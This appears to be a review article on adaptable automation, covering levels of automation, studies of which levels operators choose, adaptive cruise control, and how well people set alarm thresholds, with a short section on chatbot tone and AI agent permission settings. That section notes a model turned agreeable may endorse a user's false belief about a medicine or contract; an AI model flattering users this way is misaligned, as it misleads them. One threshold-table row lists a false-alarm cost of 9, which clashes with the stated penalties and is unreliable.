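# Whether users set AI behaviour controls well: evidence from adaptable automation research

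## User-adjustable automation and what counts as a good setting

Adaptable automation lets users decide how much of the work the machine does and change that decision as the work goes on. The standard example is an aircraft autopilot. During a flight, the pilot can switch between flying by hand, having the computer control only the altitude or speed, and having it follow a whole programmed route. Researchers have run experiments on such controls since the 1990s, many of them in aviation and other work where mistakes are dangerous. Ordinary computer users now have similar controls, which let them change how a chatbot talks or how much an AI agent may do without asking. It is an open question whether users set these controls well.

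In July 2013 the pilot flying Asiana Airlines flight 214 into San Francisco was too high. To descend faster, the pilot selected an autopilot mode called flight level change speed, which takes the aircraft toward the altitude the crew has entered. That altitude was above the aircraft, so the autopilot began a climb. According to the NTSB, the US agency that investigates air accidents, the pilot then disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. This put the autothrottle, which manages engine power, into a hold mode in which it does not control airspeed. None of the three pilots watching the instruments noticed the change. The aircraft lost speed and hit a seawall short of the runway, and three passengers died.

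The pilot had a sensible aim but picked a setting that worked against it, and trying to fix that mistake changed a second setting as a side effect. The usual advice to pilots would not have helped much. One of Airbus's golden rules for pilots is to use the correct level of automation for the task (Airbus, 2022). Singapore's aviation authority, CAAS, describes a review of 16 airlines' automation policies in which the most common rule was to use the level that will "best support the desired operation of the aircraft". It adds that the rule works only if the crew understands the current mode and can judge whether another would suit better. The European regulator, EASA, advises that the correct level is often "the one the pilot feels the most comfortable with". But comfort is a different standard from fit to the task, since a pilot can feel comfortable with a mode that is about to start an unwanted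 climb.

### Levels and stages of automation

Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, studied how people might operate undersea vehicles and their mechanical arms from a distance. Their ten-level scale became the field's common way of describing how much a machine does. Prinzel (2003), in *Team-Centered Perspective for Adaptive Automation Design*, gives a later version by Sheridan, which runs roughly as follows:

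1. The computer gives no help and the person does everything.
2. The computer lays out all the possible actions.
3. It cuts the possibilities down to a few.
4. It recommends one.
5. It carries out its recommendation if the person approves.
6. It carries out its recommendation unless the person vetoes it within a set time.
7. It acts, and always tells the person afterwards.
8. It acts, and tells the person only on request.
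9. It acts, and itself determines whether to tell the person.
10. It decides and acts alone, and takes no notice of the person.

Up to level 5, nothing happens until the person acts, while from level 6 upwards the action goes ahead unless the person steps in, if stepping in is possible. Feigh, Dorneich and Hayes (2012), in *Toward a Characterization of Adaptive Systems*, call these management by permission and management by exception, terms from aviation. They point out that the difference is in who has the final say, since the machine performs the task either way. Levels 7, 8 and 9 differ only in what the person is told afterwards, which directly affects whether anyone notices a bad setting. For risky and uncertain tasks, the FAA's *Automation* (2003), a chapter of the US aviation regulator's design standard, recommends that the machine do no more than suggest a preferred option, which is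 level 4.

A single number doesn't show what kind of work the machine has taken over. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) therefore splits a task into four stages, each of which can have its own level of automation: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. A collision-avoidance system might automatically track nearby aircraft and work out which one is converging, but leave the decision to climb to the pilot. A more automated system would recommend the climb or fly it. User controls also affect different stages. Moving an alarm's threshold changes the analysis stage, because it changes which events the system reports, while switching on an autopilot automates the action stage.

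Parasuraman and colleagues also warn that automation changes human work as well as replacing some of it, as when a pilot stops steering and starts monitoring. Feigh and colleagues add that the pilot usually remains responsible for the outcome after the machine takes over, and that the scale of levels does not show who has responsibility or authority. One system can also operate at several levels at once if the user delegates some parts of a job and keeps others.

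Shneiderman (2020) has a more basic objection to the scale. It runs from human control to computer autonomy, so more of one must mean less of the other. Shneiderman treats them as two separate dimensions and argues that designers should aim for high levels of both. A thermostat shows that this is possible, because it runs the heating by itself at a temperature the householder picks. Adaptable automation depends on the same separation. Someone who chooses level 7 gives up approving each action but keeps control of the level.

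### Who changes the level

In fixed automation, which much of the literature calls static, designers divide the work between user and system in advance, and the division can't be changed during the task. In adaptive automation, the system changes its own level of automation in response to events, the user's performance or signs of the user's mental state. In adaptable automation, the user changes the level. A phone that always rings is fixed, one that silences itself when the calendar shows a meeting is adaptive, and one with a mute switch is adaptable.

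Adaptive systems need a trigger, and Aricò, Borghini and colleagues (2016) describe the main options in *Adaptive Automation Triggered by EEG-Based Mental Workload Index*: critical events, such as an emergency that will probably overload the operator; a drop in measured performance; and signals from the body. Their system, for air traffic controllers, estimates mental load from electrical activity at the scalp. Once the estimate passes a limit set in an earlier calibration run, the system removes aircraft that will not cross the controller's sector from the radar screen and shows only critical alarms, without the controller having to ask.

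That is also the main argument for letting the machine choose. Prinzel quotes the engineer William Rouse, who reasoned in 1988 that the aid would probably have to start the change itself, because the person who needs help is the one with too much to do. The FAA adds that tired people may not recognise the best moment to use automation. Feigh and colleagues concede that a change the user makes takes input, time and attention.

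The argument for user control is that an adaptive system has to guess what its user needs. In an example from Feigh and colleagues, a system that guesses badly during an engine failure gives the pilot routine weather updates when the pilot needs the nearest emergency landing site. The FAA's guidance also notes that users prefer to be in control, and advises against help that arrives unexpectedly or when the user may not want it. Much of the disagreement is about how to weigh users' knowledge of their own needs, some of which a sensor may miss, against the attention it takes to act on that knowledge, sometimes when they have the least to spare.

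The literature does not clearly separate the terms "adaptive" and "adaptable". Feigh and colleagues discuss adaptive and adaptable systems together, and Prinzel describes pilot and system as sharing control over adaptive automation. A finding about "adaptive automation" can therefore concern changes that users made themselves.

### Workload, awareness and misplaced trust

Workload is the mental demand a task makes on a person, relative to what that person can handle. Researchers usually measure it with the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a questionnaire in which people rate a task's mental demand, physical demand and time pressure, along with their own effort, frustration and performance, after they finish it. The ratings combine into a score from 0 to 100. A lower score is not always better, since, as Aricò and colleagues note, performance suffers from too little demand as well as too much.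 A single rating at the end also obscures brief peaks in workload. This is a drawback for research on adjustable controls, because using the control may take only a few seconds but come at a bad time.

Situation awareness is a person's grasp of what is going on, what it means and what is likely to happen next. It includes knowing what the automation is doing. The Asiana crew did not know that the autothrottle had stopped managing their speed.

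Complacency means checking an automated system less than its failure rate and the stakes warrant. According to the FAA's guidance, constant high reliability may lead people to monitor less carefully. By this definition, though, someone who rarely checks a system is not complacent if it almost never fails and a failure would do little harm.

Miscalibration is a mismatch between how reliable people think a system or their own work is and how reliable it really is. It differs from complacency, which is a fault of behaviour rather than belief, and either can occur without the other. A busy operator may know that a system makes mistakes and still stop checking it. Miscalibration can lead users to choose a poor setting even when they reason carefully, because they start from wrong beliefs. A person who overrates the machine will tend to hand over too much, and one who overrates their own skill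 will tend to hand over too little.

### Four yardsticks for a good setting

Judging whether a setting is good requires something to compare it with. This applies, for example, when a nurse chooses the heart rate at which a bedside monitor sounds its alarm.

The strictest comparison is with a calculated optimum. If the hospital knows how often the dangerous event happens, how well the monitor separates it from harmless variation, and how much worse a missed event is than a false alarm, signal detection theory (the mathematics of telling signals from noise) gives the threshold with the least expected harm. The hospital can then measure how far the nurse's setting is above or below that threshold. But someone has to judge how much worse a missed event is, and the hospital, the nurse and the patient may not agree. A simple calculation also assumes that people respond to every alarm in the same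 way. The FAA warns in its guidance that when an alarm is probably false, people tend to ignore it, mistrust it or turn it off. A threshold that is ideal for the monitor alone may therefore be a poor one for the monitor and the nurse together.

A researcher can avoid the pricing problem by comparing nurses who set their own threshold with nurses who work at a fixed one. This comparison also counts the effort of using the control, because any time the nurses spend on it affects their results. The outcome depends heavily on which fixed threshold the researcher picks. Beating a bad one proves little, and a designer would have to know the best one beforehand to use it. Even a fair comparison mixes the value of the settings with the effect of having chosen them. The researcher could separate the two by giving another group the same settings without letting them choose.

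Comparing user-chosen with machine-chosen settings is more practical, since it bears on who should adjust them. The result depends as much on the quality of the machine as on the skill of the user. Almost any user will look skilled compared with a poor automatic trigger. If the trigger has information that the nurse lacks, the nurse will look worse, but that would be a reason to show the nurse the information before taking the control away.

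The remaining standard is the user's own considered preference, meaning what the nurse would choose after trying the alternatives and learning the drawbacks of each. The current setting is weak evidence of that preference because it may be a default that nobody ever changed. EASA's advice about comfort is close to this standard but omits the most important part, that the preference be considered. Researchers can get closer by asking people again after they have spent time using several settings, to see whether their choice holds.

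These yardsticks can favour different settings on the same ward. The calculation might favour a sensitive alarm. Nurses given that alarm might catch more emergencies and report a higher workload. An adaptive alarm that went quiet at busy times might lower the workload but leave the nurses less sure which patients it was still covering. After a month of each, the nurses might prefer something quieter than either. All these measurements could be correct, because each yardstick puts weight on different things. The best setting can also depend on which outcome a researcher measures. Feigh and colleagues cite work by Kaber and Endsley in which the best level of automation depended on the operator's role and on the measure. Anyone who claims that users choose badly therefore has to specify the yardstick and the outcome.

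### Controls over a chatbot's manner and an agent's freedom

An attribute control changes the manner of a language model's responses, such as their warmth, length, formality or agreeableness. It can be a slider, a menu of personalities or a box for written instructions, and developers can build it by changing either the text the model receives or the model itself. It mostly doesn't change how work is divided between the user and the model. In classifying what an adjustable system can change, Feigh and colleagues distinguish who does the task, when, how the system interacts with the user and what information it presents. An attribute control mainly changes the last two.

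A user's preference counts for more in setting an AI's tone than in setting a medical alarm. Whether a patient's heart is failing does not depend on what the nurse likes, and a missed warning harms the patient. The nurse's preference still matters, largely because people switch off alarms they cannot stand. With tone, there is often no outside fact to show that a reader who wants short, dry answers should have chosen warm ones, and the reader bears most of the consequences.

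Agreeableness fits this argument less well. A user who turns it up may get a model that agrees with their false belief about a medicine or a contract, so the setting can lead to factual errors. People may also enjoy flattery in the moment but not want it on reflection, so a setting that pleases them can still fail the test of considered preference.

An autonomy setting determines which actions an AI agent may take without asking its user. An agent here is a language model that can take actions such as running commands, editing files or sending messages. The setting is a level-of-automation control in nearly the original sense. An agent that waits for approval before every command works at level 5, and one that acts and then reports works at level 7. A user may want level 7 for reading files and level 5 for deleting them. Part of the choice is reasonably a matter of preference, since people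 differ in how many interruptions they will tolerate. How much risk to accept of the agent deleting the wrong folder is much less a matter of preference, particularly when the folder contains other people's work.

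## Which levels operators choose and how often they change them

People who can choose among several levels of automation mostly settle on one near the middle and seldom leave it. The main evidence comes from *How operators make use of wide-choice adaptable automation* (2017), which pools five experiments with 154 people in total. They ran a computer simulation of a complex workplace and could choose from as many as six levels. About 95% of them had one clearly preferred level, which they used more than half the time. Participants strongly favoured intermediate levels over those near either end of the scale. Most switched levels rarely, and usually made only small adjustments when they did.

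### A preferred level near the middle

Researchers often study adaptable automation with simulated life-support systems. O'Hara and Higgins (2020) describe one in *Adaptive Automation*, a review for the US nuclear regulator. Graduate students managed a cabin's oxygen, temperature and humidity, each of which had a normal range and could be adjusted by hand. The system had five levels of automation, and the computer controlled more of these quantities at each higher level. Other simulations vary how much help the operator gets with faults. In one by Lorenz and colleagues, the computer guided students through finding a fault at the lowest level. At the medium level, it diagnosed the fault and recommended actions. At the highest level, it also carried out those actions unless the student objected within 45 seconds.

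Using one of six levels for more than half the time suggests a strong preference, since an even split would put only 17% of the time on each. Most people also switched rarely, so they can't have spent the remaining time moving constantly between levels.

In an experiment with 40 people and a six-level process-control simulation, most chose an intermediate level that relieved them of most tasks but left the decisions to them. This is close to level 5 on Sheridan's scale, where the computer acts once the person approves. These operators may have wanted to hand off as much work as they could while keeping the final say, rather than wanting a moderate amount of automation. Users of coding agents face the same trade-off when they choose a permission mode.

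People with limited use of their arms gave a similar answer about assistive robots. In *Adaptive Control in Assistive Application* (2024), participants rated how much automation they wanted on a scale from 0 (fully manual) to 10 (fully autonomous). The most common answer was 5, the other answers were spread fairly evenly over the lower levels, and nobody favoured the highest ones. Participants thought some automation was helpful or even essential, but staying independent of technical devices mattered to them.

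Some of this preference for the middle may come from the levels' position on the menu. People who are unsure often pick the midpoint of a rating scale, and a new operator facing six levels may assume that the extremes are for unusual situations. A researcher could test this by removing the two lowest levels. Operators drawn to the middle would then choose higher levels, while those who want a particular division of work would keep choosing the same one.

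Preferences also varied strongly among the 40 operators. Fixing everyone at the most popular level would therefore give many people a level they would not have chosen. In *Calibrating Adaptable Automation to Individuals*, Thropp, Oron-Gilad and colleagues (2018) examined whether attentional control, the ability to direct and hold one's attention, affects which level people prefer.

### When the automation is unreliable

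If a system starts making more mistakes, its user should normally hand over less work to it or check it more. The experiment with 40 operators tested how people cope with such a change. In three hours of training, some operators used a system that was 100% reliable and others used one that was 50% reliable. In the two-and-a-half-hour test session, reliability was either 100% or 60%, so some people went from a perfect system to a poor one and others saw a poor system improve.

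Most operators still did not switch often. Low reliability during the test hurt their performance and self-confidence, while reliability during training made little difference to their performance or complacency. But if the researchers divided people evenly, each combination of training and test reliability had only about ten people, so they could easily have missed a moderate effect of training. They also found what they called complacency among people whose system was fully reliable.

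Staying at one level doesn't prove that an operator ignored the system's mistakes. Someone who already makes all the decisions can respond to bad advice by rejecting more of it, and a record of level changes wouldn't show this. To find out whether operators adapted, researchers would also need to record how often each operator checked and overruled the system.

People respond quickly to reliability when the control is a simple switch and mistakes have immediate consequences. In one driving simulator study, 16 people followed a lead car and could turn an automated driving system on or off at any time. Errors lowered an on-screen score, and a better score earned a bigger reward. The drivers used a reliable cruise control 77% of the time and an unreliable one 43% of the time. When the system also kept the car in its lane, the figures were 68% and 32%. For roughly the first 50 seconds, drivers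 used the unreliable versions slightly more than the reliable ones, then began to turn the unreliable ones off.

In three of the four conditions, the best drivers in that experiment also switched more often than the worst and left the automation on for shorter periods. But this compares only three high scorers with two low scorers. Even a larger sample would not show that switching raised the scores, because skilled drivers may have more attention to spare for switching.

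How much of the job a single control covers also matters. O'Hara and Higgins describe an experiment by Shaw and colleagues in which students controlled three drones and could choose how much to automate. When something happened that the automation could not handle, the students took manual control of the affected tasks and automated more of the rest. With one overall level, they would have had to lower the automation everywhere to get manual control of any task, which is a good reason not to change the level. However, students who could choose a level did not handle the unexpected event significantly better than those who did everything by hand.

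### Cruise control in traffic and under distraction

Adaptive cruise control keeps a car at a speed the driver has set and slows it down behind slower vehicles. Halin, Van Droogenbroeck and Devue (2025), in *Effects of Cognitive Distraction and Driving Environment Complexity on Adaptive Cruise Control*, studied when people turn it on. In a simulator, 29 drivers each drove the same route six times, through a small town and around a three-lane highway, taking about eight minutes each time. They drove it twice in each of three traffic conditions, once with no other task and once while answering spoken sums such as 83 + 42. They could use cruise control as much or as little as they wanted.

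| Traffic on the route | Time with cruise control on, no sums | Time on, with sums | Times turned on per drive, no sums | Times turned on, with sums |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 37 vehicles | 51.6% | 53.4% | 3.4 | 3.1 |
| 80 vehicles | 50.3% | 49.8% | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| 80 vehicles and three roadworks zones | 43.3% | 41.7% | 4.0 | 3.7 |

Averaged over drives with and without sums, drivers had cruise control on for 52.5% of the time in the lightest traffic and 42.5% in the most complex, a statistically significant difference (p = .022). Halin and colleagues class the overall effect of traffic as medium-sized (partial eta squared = .136). Traffic accounted for about 14% of the variation left after removing stable differences between drivers and the effects of distraction. The number of times drivers turned the system on did not change significantly with traffic.

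The roadworks probably mattered more than the traffic. Increasing traffic from 37 vehicles to 80 reduced use by only 2.5 percentage points, which was not significant. In the roadworks zones the speed limit fell from 90 to 70 km/h. The cruise control did not adjust to the new limit, so drivers who wanted to keep it on had to lower the set speed in steps of 5 km/h and raise it again afterwards. The simulator's brake pedal also did nothing while cruise control was on, so drivers had to press a button before they could brake. In a real car, braking normally switches the system off. Some drivers may have turned it off early because they expected to need the brake, and they might not do that in their own cars.

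Turning cruise control off in the roadworks may also have been the right choice. Drivers drifted less from side to side with it on in the two simpler conditions. In the roadworks condition the benefit was smaller and no longer statistically significant, so drivers used the system least where it seemed to help least. The comparison is imperfect because drivers chose when to turn cruise control on, and probably did so on easier stretches of road.

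Distracting drivers with arithmetic made almost no difference to how much they used cruise control, which was on for 48.4% of the time without the sums and 48.3% with them. Yet they rated driving safely as clearly harder while doing the sums. This fits Rouse's old worry that people who need help are too busy to ask for it. In the questionnaires, however, participants reported both using cruise control to help them cope with the sums and finding it hard to turn on in complex traffic while distracted. If some drivers used it more and others less, the average would not show either change.

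Differences between drivers were much larger than the effect of traffic. In the roadworks condition without sums, one driver never turned cruise control on and another had it on for 69% of the time. Like the operators in the process-control experiments, these drivers seem to have had individual habits. But they changed the setting far more often, turning the system on three or four times in eight minutes. They had obvious reasons to, since the route went from a town with traffic lights to a highway and back.

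### Inertia or good sense

Operators who rarely switch levels may be showing inertia, keeping a setting even though a change would be worth the trouble. Or the change may not be worth it, because the current level is good enough or because switching takes too much effort.

Suppose that choosing a new level takes 20 seconds of attention, and that the better level then saves two seconds of work a minute. The operator needs ten minutes to recover the time spent choosing. If conditions shift every five minutes, the operator is right never to change the level. Switching can also interrupt the task. O'Hara and Higgins cite an experiment by Di Nocera and colleagues in which changes between manual and automatic modes disrupted students' play in Tetris. The small steps in the pooled experiments could reflect either caution or mere reluctance to change levels.

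A middle level may often be good enough. An analysis of 18 experiments by Onnasch and colleagues, summarised by O'Hara and Higgins, found that more automation improves results while it works and worsens them when it fails. An operator who cannot predict the next failure might therefore sensibly choose a level in between. But a middle level is not always safe. In a fault-finding simulation by Lorenz and colleagues, the computer gave no help in 10% of trials, and people used to the medium or high level did worse in those trials. Those at the lowest level performed more consistently.

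*Enabling Situation Awareness Under High Levels of Automation* (Le Blanc, Spielman and colleagues, 2015) reports two experiments that tested more directly whether people do better when they can change the level of automation than when it is fixed at an intermediate level. Both used a simulated chemical plant. At the fixed level, the computer proposed actions, the person picked one and the computer carried it out. With adaptable automation, people could do each of four tasks themselves or hand it over to the computer. The first experiment, with 101 students, found no difference between the two arrangements. In the second, people with adaptable automation ran the plant better in normal conditions but did not handle faults better.

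There is also evidence of inertia. Before the cruise-control experiment, 26 of the 29 drivers said they were in favour of driving assistance features, but only 18 said they used them regularly. Some of the others had a preference against using them, because they disliked the features, felt no need for them or wanted full control of the car. Others forgot to turn them on.

Forgetting matters most when a system has a default, because a user who never thinks about the control keeps whatever setting the designer chose. In the simulator, cruise control was off at the start of each drive, and drivers left it off throughout in only 6 of the 174 drives. This is a poor guide to everyday behaviour, because the researchers had just trained everyone to use cruise control and told them they could use it. Halin and colleagues cite research on real roads by Gershon and colleagues, who found that drivers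 often changed the automation level themselves. Many of these changes had little to do with immediate danger and came from a mismatch between what the system did and what the driver expected or preferred.

People may also stop looking once they find something that works. *Levels of Automation for a Mobile Robot Teleoperated by a Caregiver* (2021) describes users as accepting an easily found option that meets some minimum standard. This is reasonable when searching takes effort and the options differ little, but it's a poor strategy when a much better level is one step away. The evidence that these users adapted the controls successfully came from their satisfaction ratings, which could be equally high in both cases because someone who has never tried the better level has no reason to be dissatisfied.

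The simplest way to tell whether operators keep a level out of inertia or good sense would be to assign their starting levels at random. If they all ended up at about the same level, the starting point would not explain their choice. If those who began at level 2 stayed at 2 and those who began at level 5 stayed at 5, either they stayed out of inertia or the level made little difference. To find out which, researchers would need other groups who worked at each level without a choice, so that they could measure how much worse operators did by staying where they started.

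Experimenters could then change the conditions halfway through, enough to make a different level clearly better, and record how long people took to switch levels. Repeating this with a control that takes one button press and another that takes several would show how much of the delay came from the effort of switching. If people still didn't switch when it took almost no effort and the benefit was large, a sensible weighing of effort against benefit would no longer explain their behaviour.

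In *Explicit control of adaptive automation under different levels of environmental stress*, Sauer, Kao and colleagues (2011) assigned 60 people to free, prompted or forced choice of automation in a process-control simulation, and compared the three under high and low noise. The same design could also test for inertia. If people who had been content with a level changed it when prompted and then did better, they had probably been neglecting the control. But a prompt can also make people feel they are expected to change something, so a change that brought no improvement would be weak evidence that they should have made it sooner.

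## Whether users can find the right alarm threshold

People tend to move an alarm threshold in the right direction but not far enough, and they give too little weight to how serious each kind of mistake is. Researchers can judge a choice of threshold more precisely than a choice of automation level, because they can calculate the best threshold and how much worse any other would perform.

### Hits, misses and false alarms

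An alarm turns a measurement into a yes-or-no answer. A smoke alarm measures the smoke in the air and sounds if there is more than a certain amount, which is its threshold. Signal detection theory, which Meyer and Kuchar (2020), in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*, date to the 1940s, sorts the results into four outcomes:

- A hit: there is a fire and the alarm sounds.
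- A miss: there is a fire and the alarm stays silent.
- A false alarm: there is no fire and the alarm sounds.
- A correct rejection: there is no fire and the alarm stays silent.

Burnt toast can produce as much smoke as the start of a real fire, so no smoke alarm threshold prevents both missed fires and false alarms. Lowering the threshold catches more fires but causes more false alarms, and raising it does the reverse.

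This trade-off is worse when the alarm's sensitivity, d′ ("d-prime"), is lower. Sensitivity is the distance, in standard deviations, between the average measurement when there is a fire and the average when there isn't. The usual version of the theory assumes that both sets of measurements follow bell curves of the same width. If d′ is 0, the curves coincide and the alarm is useless. With a threshold halfway between the two averages, an alarm with a d′ of 1 catches 69% of fires and sounds on 31% of the occasions when there is no fire. At a d′ of 2.5, those figures are 89% and 11%. Users can easily change the threshold, but they can rarely improve the sensitivity, because it depends on the sensor.

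### Calculating the best threshold

Suppose a factory has a system that measures the density of each item and flags it as faulty if the density is above a threshold. Now the factory raises the threshold by a tiny amount. The only items this affects are those right at the border, which the system used to flag and now lets through. Some of them are intact, so the factory gains a correct rejection in place of a false alarm. Others are faulty, so it gets a miss in place of a hit. Raising the threshold is worthwhile as long as the gains are larger than the losses, and the best threshold is the point where they are equal:

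(1 − p) × f_N × (V_CR − V_FA) = p × f_S × (V_hit − V_miss)

- p is the proportion of items that are faulty.
- f_S is how common the borderline measurement is among faulty items, and f_N is how common it is among intact ones. They are the heights of the two bell curves at the threshold.
- V_hit, V_miss, V_FA and V_CR are the values of a hit, a miss, a false alarm and a correct rejection. A cost is a negative value.

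The ratio f_S/f_N is called β (beta), and it describes how strict a threshold is. Rearranging the equation gives its best value, β*:

β* = ((1 − p)/p) × ((V_CR − V_FA)/(V_hit − V_miss))

If β* is 10, the system should flag an item only when its measurement is at least ten times as common among faulty items as among intact ones. β* rises as faults become rarer and as false alarms become more harmful relative to misses. Researchers usually report the threshold as a natural logarithm, ln β. A value of 0 is a neutral threshold, halfway between the average measurements for faulty and intact items. Positive values are stricter, so the system flags fewer items, and negative values are more lenient.

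A real machine's control is marked in units such as density, so the user also has to convert β into those units. Dividing ln β by d′, the system's sensitivity, gives the threshold's distance from the halfway point in standard deviations, so the user needs to know d′ as well.

### Students setting the threshold on an inspection line

*User Settings of Cue Thresholds for Binary Categorization Decisions* (Botzer, Meyer and colleagues, 2010) tested how close people come to this optimum. In the first experiment, 72 industrial engineering students ran a simulated inspection line. The system showed a red light for each item it classed as faulty and a green light for the rest, and the student then chose whether to produce or discard the item. The students could not see the measurements, so the light was their only information about each item. They set the threshold by moving a marker along a bar,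 and could move it again after every ten items.

The items came in batches of 40, with a fault rate of either 15% or 85%. In half of the batches, students lost 120 points for producing a faulty item (a miss) and 50 for discarding an intact one (a false alarm). In the other half, these penalties were reversed. Correct decisions scored zero. Every student worked through all four combinations of fault rate and penalties, which were shown on the screen, and could earn up to about $7 depending on their score.

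One group of students had no further information. A second group saw the system's diagnostic values at the threshold they were considering, which were the proportion of faulty items that would get a red light and the proportion of intact items that would get a green one. The remaining students saw its predictive values, which were the proportion of red lights that would be correct and the proportion of green lights that would be correct. Unlike diagnostic values, predictive values depend on how common faults are. With a d′ of 2.5 and a neutral threshold, a red light is correct 60% of the time if 15% of items are faulty, and 98% of the time if 85% are.

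Students who saw predictive values lost the fewest points, an average of 8.67 per item. Those who saw diagnostic values lost 9.87, and those who saw neither lost 11.75. Only the difference between the predictive-value group and the group that saw neither was statistically significant.

All the groups moved the threshold in the right direction, making it stricter when faults were rare and when false alarms were expensive, but not far enough. When the fault rate went from high to low, they should have raised ln β by about 3.5, but on average they raised it by 1.9. When the costs changed, they should have shifted it by 1.75, but they shifted it by less than 0.5.

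A second experiment, with 57 students, compared these two reactions directly. The starting condition had a 30% fault rate and a high penalty for false alarms, for which the best ln β is 1.72. Botzer and colleagues then changed either the fault rate or the penalties, with each change lowering the best threshold by the same amount. A student who weighed both properly would have reacted to them equally. Students lost an average of 7.48 points per item with predictive values, 9.5 with diagnostic values and 12.76 with neither. This time, both groups with extra information did significantly better than the group without it.

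The average thresholds from the two experiments were as follows:

| Fault rate | Cost of a miss | Cost of a false alarm | Best ln β | Chosen with predictive values | Chosen with diagnostic values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 120 | 50 | 0.86 | 1.72 | 0.38 |
| 15% | 50 | 120 | 2.61 | 1.92 | 1.17 |
| 85% | 120 | 50 | −2.61 | −1.88 | −0.77 |
| 85% | 50 | 120 | −0.86 | −1.73 | −0.04 |
| 30% | 50 | 120 | 1.72 | 1.30 | 0.51 |
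| 30% | 50 | 9 | −0.87 | 0.39 | −0.41 |
| 85% | 50 | 120 | −0.86 | −1.61 | −0.34 |

Students with predictive values reacted to the fault rate about as much as they should have, but in the first experiment they hardly reacted to the costs. At a 15% fault rate, their threshold was nearly the same whichever mistake was more expensive. Students with diagnostic values reacted more to the costs but kept their thresholds too close to neutral throughout. When a miss cost more than five times as much as a false alarm, their threshold was lenient, which was the right direction, while the predictive-value group's was still somewhat strict.

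The students' explanations help account for this pattern. Many said they looked for a threshold that put one of the percentages on the screen at about 95% and kept the other at about 85%. This works fairly well with predictive values, because the thresholds that produce those percentages change with the fault rate. With diagnostic values, it keeps the threshold near the middle, because any strict or lenient setting pushes one of the percentages below 80%. Botzer and colleagues therefore doubt that students with predictive values deliberately ignored the costs. The students may just have been unwilling to accept a percentage that looked low. They had all taken statistics courses, where 95% is a familiar standard, so other people might aim for a different number.

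Studies in this field often find that people shift their threshold too little, which researchers call "sluggish beta". Meyer and Kuchar list examples from factory inspection, reading dental X-rays and detecting military targets. In most of the earlier experiments, people could not set a threshold directly, so researchers inferred how strict people were from their hits and false alarms. Botzer and colleagues found that people also shifted too little when they could set the threshold directly and see some of its consequences beforehand.

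### What a poor threshold costs

The second row of the table makes a useful worked example. With a fault rate of 15%, a miss costing 50 points and a false alarm costing 120:

β* = (0.85/0.15) × ((0 + 120)/(0 + 50)) = 5.67 × 2.4 = 13.6

The natural logarithm of 13.6 is 2.61. To find out what the students' thresholds cost, it is also necessary to know the sensitivity. A d′ of 2.5 fits the hit and correct-rejection rates that Botzer and colleagues report. The expected loss per item is then 0.15 × 50 × the miss rate, plus 0.85 × 120 × the false-alarm rate, assuming that the student obeys every light:

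| Threshold | ln β | Faulty items caught | Intact items discarded | Red lights that are right | Points lost per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 2.61 | 58% | 1.1% | 90% | 4.2 |
| Average with predictive values | 1.92 | 69% | 2.2% | 85% | 4.6 |
| Average with diagnostic values | 1.17 | 78% | 4.3% | 76% | 6.0 |
| Neutral | 0 | 89% | 10.6% | 60% | 11.6 |
| No system, produce everything | – | 0% | 0% | – | 7.5 |

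The best threshold lets through 42% of the faulty items, because catching more would mean discarding more intact items, at a loss of 120 points each. A student who could see the 42% figure might well reject the setting as too careless. The predictive-value group's average threshold achieves about 90% of the saving the system could provide over producing everything, while the diagnostic-value group's achieves less than half.

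If the student obeys the red light, a neutral threshold is worse than having no inspection system. Discarding an item has a lower expected loss than letting it through only if the red light is right at least 71% of the time. In this example, any ln β below about 0.75 makes the red light too unreliable to follow.

The advantage of predictive values also depends on the penalties for errors. If a miss loses 120 points and a false alarm 50, as in the first row of the earlier table, the same calculation gives a loss of 5.6 points for the best threshold, 6.3 for the predictive-value group's average threshold and 5.9 for the diagnostic-value group's. Students who saw predictive values were too strict here because they mostly followed the fault rate.

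Actual losses were higher than these figures suggest. Averaged over the four combinations in the first experiment, students using the best thresholds would have lost about 5 points per item, but even the predictive-value group lost 8.67. One reason is that thresholds varied widely between students, with standard deviations of around 2 in ln β. If one student is much too strict and another much too lenient, their average threshold can be optimal even though both lose points. Students also went against the light in 5 to 10% of cases. Botzer and colleagues regard this as a mistake, which it was for anyone with a reasonable threshold, but a student whose threshold was far too low would have been sensible to ignore some of the red lights.

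### What users cannot see

The students in these experiments had an advantage over most people who set alarms, because the screen showed them the fault rate and the exact penalty for each mistake. Meyer and Sheridan (2017) argue in *The Intricacies of User Adjustments of Alerting Thresholds* that users often cannot find the right threshold, because the necessary information is hard to collect and users react strongly to false alarms.

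Both problems are worst when the event is rare. Suppose a dangerous event occurs in one of every 1,000 checks and an alarm with a d′ of 2.5 has a neutral threshold. In 10,000 checks there will be about ten events. The alarm will catch about nine, miss one and sound falsely about 1,055 times. The user hears every false alarm but may never find out about the miss, especially if it did no harm. Ten events are also too few to show how well the alarm works. An alarm that catches only 70% of events has a 15% chance of catching at least nine out of ten.

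If a miss does 1,000 times as much harm as a false alarm, β* is almost exactly 1, so the neutral threshold is the best one. But fewer than one alert in 100 is right at that threshold, so this user would have good reason to think it was too low. Raising it until 80% of alerts were right would mean catching only about 4% of the dangerous events. These numbers are invented, but the problem is general. Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995) note that even a very sensitive detector with a very strict threshold often gives mostly false warnings, because dangerous conditions are so rare.

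Predictive values also help users less when dangerous events are rare. Botzer and colleagues point out that if fewer than one item in 1,000 were faulty, people who insist on a high percentage of correct alerts would choose extremely strict thresholds and detect very few faults. They recommend showing predictive values when the fault rate matters more than the costs and is not very low. Many safety alarms meet neither condition. In general, they advise calculating the threshold and setting it automatically wherever possible.

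However, an automatic setting also requires the right information, some of which may be available only to the user. Botzer and colleagues give the example of a cook making a stir-fry, who has good reason to want a less sensitive smoke alarm for a while. They also mention children's intensive care, where a normal heart rate depends on the child's age, so a single threshold for all patients can produce too many alarms for some. The manufacturer usually knows more than the user about the sensor's sensitivity, while the nurse or cook knows more about the present situation, and neither has all the inputs to the formula.

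### When a wrong threshold does little harm

Users may not need to find the exact best threshold. In an early experiment on adjustable warnings (Lehto, Papastavrou and Giffen, 1998), people who adjusted the warning threshold themselves moved it in the wrong direction about 30% of the time, but still did nearly as well as people whose system automatically used the best one.

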